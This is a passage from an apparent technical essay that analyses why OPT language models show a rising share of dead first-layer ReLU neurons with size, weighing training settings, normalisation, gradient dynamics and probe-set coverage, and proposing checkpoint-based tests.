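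OPT's starting weights look more promising. Zhang and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.006 at every size, and divided this by √(2L) for output layers, where L is the number of layers. In Li and colleagues' theorem, the average push on a firing neuron is pᵢ‖vᵢ‖², where pᵢ is its pre-activation and vᵢ its output weights. With OPT's starting values:

- a typical pre-activation is about 3.5 times as large in the 66B model as in the 125M model
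- ‖vᵢ‖² is about 2.25 times as large

The push would therefore be nearly eight times as strong in the larger model. But AdamW, which Meta used to train OPT, should remove most of this difference by rescaling the updates.

#### How a surplus could silence neurons

A better link to size comes from combining the push with the idea of leftover neurons. In the network Li and colleagues analysed, the gradient for a firing neuron's pre-activation is (f − y)·vᵢ, where f is the output and y the target. Suppose the other neurons together fall short of the target by a vector r. Then f − y = pᵢvᵢ − r, and the gradient is

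pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² − r·vᵢ

Training lowers the neuron's pre-activation unless r·vᵢ is larger than pᵢ‖vᵢ‖². If the other neurons already produce the target, r is zero and the gradient is positive, so the pre-activation falls whatever the neuron has learned. In a wider layer, the other neurons may leave less to correct, so training would lower the pre-activations of more neurons, and not only at the start of training.

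This supplies the missing reason for surplus neurons to weaken. It still does not determine which neurons are surplus, because any neuron in a layer with too many could be.

The small updates that *Aurora* describes under Muon would not explain why the dead fraction would rise with model size, even if AdamW had a similar flaw. The average leverage score depends on the ratio of neurons to token-vector entries, which is 4 to 1 at every OPT size.

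### Meta's training settings

The trend could also be specific to OPT. This explanation has three premises:

1. As the models grew, Meta changed some training settings and kept the amount of text fixed.
2. At least one of these choices raises the dead fraction in larger models.
3. A family trained differently would show a smaller rise or none.

According to Xia and colleagues, every OPT model trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique and the rest were repeats. The table gives training tokens per parameter, with and without repeats, along with the settings from Zhang and colleagues.

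| OPT model | Tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Batch, tokens | Updates | Warm-up updates | Weight left after decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2,400 | 1,440 | 0.0006 | 0.5M | 600,000 | 750 | Almost 0% |
| 350M | 857 | 514 | 0.0003 | 0.5M | 600,000 | 750 | 0.005% |
| 1.3B | 231 | 138 | 0.0002 | 1M | 300,000 | 375 | 4% |
| 2.7B | 111 | 67 | 0.00016 | 1M | 300,000 | 375 | 7% |
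| 6.7B | 45 | 27 | 0.00012 | 2M | 150,000 | 188 | 37% |
| 13B | 23 | 14 | 0.0001 | 4M | 75,000 | 94 | 66% |
| 30B | 10 | 6 | 0.0001 | 4M | 75,000 | 94 | 66% |
| 66B | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.00008 | 2M | 150,000 | 188 | 52% |

The learning rate rose to its peak during a warm-up of 375 million tokens, then fell linearly to a tenth of that peak. The last column shows the share of a weight's starting value that would remain at the end of training if the weight never received a gradient, given this schedule and a weight decay of 0.1.

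#### Too little text per parameter

If silent neurons come into use only after long training, the larger models would have the most neurons still unused, because they were trained on the least text per parameter. But Wild and Anderson found that first-layer neurons went from active to silent and hardly ever the reverse, which is evidence against this explanation.

Luo and colleagues provide a second argument against undertraining as the explanation. Their larger ReLU models approached the sparsity limit more slowly, so undertrained large models should have neurons that fire more often, but the opposite happens in OPT.

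Luo and colleagues explain the slower approach by treating specialisation as a way of sorting neurons into groups. If d neurons must form G groups with t₁, …, t_G members, and a neuron may belong to several groups or none, the number of possible arrangements is

T(d) = Πᵢ d! / (tᵢ! (d − tᵢ)!)

A single group that takes a quarter of the neurons can be arranged in 28 ways among 8 neurons and 1,820 ways among 16. More arrangements do not necessarily mean slower training, since training does not test them one by one. Their measurements also come from models trained on much more text relative to model size than OPT 66B, with over 300 tokens per parameter for the largest.

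Limited text could also leave a large model with more neurons than it can use. Every OPT model had the same patterns to learn from the same 180 billion unique tokens. Training provided about 8 million tokens per neuron in the 125M model and 127,000 in the 66B model. If the 66B model has neurons left over because it ran out of text to learn from, training it on more text should lower its dead fraction. If the early layers had already learned all the simple patterns worth learning, more text would make little difference.

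The training checkpoints that Xia and colleagues used would allow a direct test of whether the number of training tokens per parameter affects the dead fraction. Several of them were trained on about as many tokens per parameter as the finished 66B model.

| OPT model | Updates | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 6,000 | 6 billion | 4.6 |
| 6.7B | 14,000 | 28 billion | 4.2 |
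| 13B | 14,000 | 56 billion | 4.3 |
| 30B | 34,000 | 136 billion | 4.5 |
| 66B | 150,000 | 300 billion | 4.5 |

If tokens per parameter determine the dead fraction, all five models should have roughly the same share of dead neurons. If the share still rises from the 1.3B to the 66B model, something else must be causing the rise. The comparison would be imperfect because the learning rate had fallen much further in the finished model. The 1.3B copy may also come from too early in training, since few neurons in Wild and Anderson's model had turned off after 8,000 updates.

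#### Learning rate and weight decay

Larger OPT models were trained with lower learning rates, which should leave fewer neurons unused, based on Wild and Anderson's results. But Wild and Anderson compared learning rates at a fixed width. In a wider model, the same learning rate can change a neuron's pre-activation more because more weights change at once.

A rough calculation shows how far the two effects cancel. One AdamW update typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate η. If every weight moves in the direction that matters most for a token, the pre-activation changes by η times the sum of the absolute values in the token's vector. For a typical normalised vector with d entries, that is about 0.8dη. At the start of training, the pre-activation varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about 0.006√d. The largest change, measured in standard deviations, is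 therefore

0.8dη / (0.006√d) ≈ 133η√d

This is 2.2 for the 125M model and between about 0.95 and 1.3 for all the others, because Meta used lower learning rates for the larger models, which roughly offset their greater width. Large updates early in training might well kill neurons, but this measure gives no reason to expect them to kill a larger share in larger models.

Weight decay differs much more across the family. Weights that stopped receiving gradients early in training would shrink almost to zero by the end in the 125M model but keep at least half their size in the 66B model. If biases are exempt from decay, as is common, this could affect how many neurons recover. As a silent neuron's input weights shrink, whether it fires depends increasingly on its bias. A neuron with a positive bias would eventually fire again and could resume learning, and this would happen far more readily in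 the smaller models.

That would make the dead fraction rise with model size, but it is only a conjecture. It requires many silent neurons to have positive biases, which anyone could check for the 66B model because Meta has published its weights.

#### A precedent from quantisation

One apparent effect of size in OPT has already turned out to depend on training. OPT models above about 6 billion parameters lose accuracy sharply when both their weights and the values passing through the network are quantised to 8 bits. Several researchers attributed this to size itself, arguing that larger transformers develop outliers, extremely large values concentrated in a few coordinates, which make rounding less accurate. But BLOOM, which is about the same size as the largest OPT model, loses little accuracy.

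In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested whether training choices could explain the difference. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch, each for up to 75,000 updates, and varied a few settings. The table gives the average change in accuracy after quantisation, relative to accuracy before it.

| Setting | Values tested | Change in accuracy | OPT's value |
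|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1; 0.01; 0.001 | −0.09%; −0.26%; −1.36% | 0.1 |
| Dropout | 0; 0.1; 0.4; 0.8 | +0.32%; +0.31%; −0.27%; −0.57% | 0.1 |
| Limit on gradient size | 1; none | +0.41%; −1.36% | 1 |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.1 | bf16; fp16 | +0.32%; −0.76% | fp16 for the 175B model |

(Dropout switches off random values during training. The formats bf16 and fp16 both use 16 bits, but fp16 covers a narrower range of sizes.)

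Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best settings to train a 52-billion-parameter model, which lost only about a quarter of a percent. They conclude that the outliers are not an inevitable result of size.

These experiments make it reasonable to suspect that the rise in OPT's dead fraction has a similar origin, but they don't show which training setting is responsible. OPT's weight decay, dropout and gradient limit are all at or near values that did no harm in the experiments, so only its number format stands out. Ahmadian and colleagues also used GELU rather than OPT's ReLU, did not retrain OPT and did not count dead neurons.

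Training in fp16 might produce dead neurons because the format rounds very small numbers to zero. A neuron that fires on one token in a batch of 2 million contributes only a tiny amount to the average gradient, and the contribution would be smaller still in the larger models, which use larger batches. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this rounding in the 175B model by scaling up the error before computing gradients, so it may have been rare.

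The outliers could have a larger effect. If a coordinate of the token's vector is very large and has the same sign on every token, it acts like an extra bias. A neuron whose input weight for that coordinate has the opposite sign could then stay silent on all text. If outliers grew with model size in OPT's early layers, the share of dead neurons could grow too. To test this, a researcher could set each outlier coordinate to zero in the input to a feed-forward layer and count how many silent neurons begin to fire.

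### Layer normalisation and other parts of the design

The absence of dead neurons in the 350M model suggests that layer normalisation plays a part. To explain the rise with size as well, the argument needs three premises:

1. The position of layer normalisation affects how easily neurons fall silent.
2. The position used in the other seven models makes silence more likely.
3. This effect becomes stronger as models get wider or deeper.

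All seven models that follow the trend normalise at the same point, so the position of normalisation can explain the differences among them only if the third premise holds, and there is little evidence that it does. A stronger effect in deeper models would not fit Wild and Anderson's experiments, where extra layers tended to reduce the share of unused neurons. T5 also normalises before each feed-forward layer, but its first encoder layer has no dead neurons.

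The 350M model also has the fewest token-vector entries per layer of any OPT model, at 43 compared with 64 for the 125M model and 85 for the 1.3B model. This probably doesn't explain its lack of dead neurons, because Luo and colleagues found that deep, narrow ReLU models had fewer active neurons. Its number of updates and total weight decay match or fall between those of its neighbours.

The released configuration of the 350M model shows that its token embeddings, the stored vectors for the vocabulary, also differ from those in the rest of the family. They have only 512 entries, and a learned matrix expands them to the full 1,024. This limits the directions in which the embeddings can vary as they enter the first block. Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps neurons alive. Because the model is unusual in both its normalisation and its embeddings, comparing it with the rest of the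 family cannot show which feature matters.

Biases may also matter. OPT's feed-forward layers have them, unlike T5's. A sufficiently negative bias can keep a neuron inactive on every token even if the token vectors point in all directions, which is impossible without a bias. Singh and Sajjad likewise found many dead neurons only in the two model families with biases.

Meta initialized all of OPT's biases to zero, so any large negative ones arose during training. If dead neurons in the 66B model have much more negative biases than live ones, relative to the norm of their input weight vectors, the biases are probably part of the reason those neurons are dead. That would still not explain why training makes biases more negative in larger models.

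### Patterns missing from the probe text

Some of the silent neurons may work perfectly well on text that the probe set does not contain. For this to make the measured dead fraction rise with size:

1. Larger models must assign neurons to rarer patterns.
2. Some of these patterns must be absent from the probe set.
3. The share of neurons assigned to absent patterns must grow with the model.

The first premise fits the falling activation frequency of OPT's living neurons and Gurnee et al.'s suggestion that larger Pythia models learn rarer features. The probe set also misses some patterns, because its named sources include no fiction or film subtitles.

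The difficulty is that a layer with 70% dead neurons has about 25,800 of them. If each one fired once in 20 million tokens, always on a different token, together they would fire on about 0.13% of tokens. Most of an early layer would then be reserved for those tokens, while fewer than 11,100 neurons handled all the others. That seems unlikely, though not impossible.

AdamW makes it easier for neurons that rarely fire to learn, since an isolated small gradient can still cause a large update. With OPT's settings, a single gradient after a long run of zeros moves a weight by a total of almost six times the learning rate over the following updates, unless the gradient is rounded to zero or is too small relative to the constant AdamW adds to the denominator. A neuron that fires once in 20 million tokens would get about 15,000 such gradients during OPT's training.

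The location of the dead neurons is evidence against this explanation. Later layers represent more concepts, including very specific ones, so neurons for rare patterns should be at least as common there as in early layers. Yet nearly every neuron in the second half of OPT fires on the probe text. The explanation could still hold if later layers represent rare concepts by combining neurons that also respond to other things, while early layers use separate neurons.

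Evidence from other models also suggests that dead neurons have little function. Masking the silent neurons did no harm in the six-layer model, and in Rnj-1 nearly the same neurons counted as dead on every kind of text. Neither result applies directly to OPT.

#### Using the training text as a probe set

The copies of OPT saved during training allow a much more sensitive test. When a neuron receives no gradient, AdamW only shrinks its weights, by a factor that depends on the learning rate and is the same for every such neuron. A researcher could compare two copies of a model and look for neurons whose input and output weights shrank by this factor, apart from rounding. Such a neuron almost certainly did not fire on any of the training text between the two copies.

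Xia and colleagues list saved copies of the 30B model 4,000 updates apart for most of training. At 4 million tokens per update, each interval covers 16 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the probe set of Voita and colleagues. If nearly all of the neurons that Voita and colleagues counted as dead pass this test, rare patterns can explain only a small part of the dead fraction. If most of them fail, the silence comes largely from the choice of probe text. Repeating the comparison for the 1.3B, 6.7B and 13B models would show how much of the rise with size remains after excluding the neurons that fail.

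### The explanations against the findings

In the table, "for" means that the finding would be expected if the explanation were correct, and "against" means that the explanation does not account for the finding without further assumptions. A dash means that the finding has no clear bearing on the explanation.

| Finding | Leftover neurons | Downward push | OPT's settings | Layer normalisation | Rare patterns |
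|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons lie in OPT's early layers | For | For | – | – | Against |
| Living neurons fire less often in larger OPT models | For | – | Against, if undertraining is the cause | – | For |
| The 350M model has no dead neurons | Against | Against | Against | For | Against |
| T5-Base has none in its first encoder layer | – | Against, as the only cause | For | Against, as the only cause | – |
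| Wider layers leave a larger share unused in the six-layer model | For | – | – | – | For |
| A narrower six-layer model leaves a similar share unused | Against | For | – | – | – |
| Surviving neurons in that model's first layer fire often | Against | – | – | – | Against |
| Masking unused neurons does no measurable harm | For | For | – | – | Weakly against |
| Does it give a reason for the rise with size? | Yes | Only together with leftover neurons | Possibly, but no setting identified | No | Yes |

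Leftover neurons and the downward push combine most naturally, because greater width would create surplus neurons and the push would silence them. Neither explanation accounts for both steps alone. The combination still doesn't easily explain the narrower six-layer model, unless only a certain fraction of starting weights can develop into useful neurons, as Wild and Anderson suggest. But a fixed fraction would keep the dead share the same at every width, so the rise would have to come from an additional surplus.

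Normalisation or training settings could determine how readily a surplus neuron falls silent, which could explain why a similar surplus leads to dead neurons in one model family and not in another. Rare patterns are an alternative explanation for the same silent neurons, since a neuron reserved for a rare phrase is not surplus. A layer can contain both kinds, though, and the share of each may differ between the 1.3B and the 66B model.
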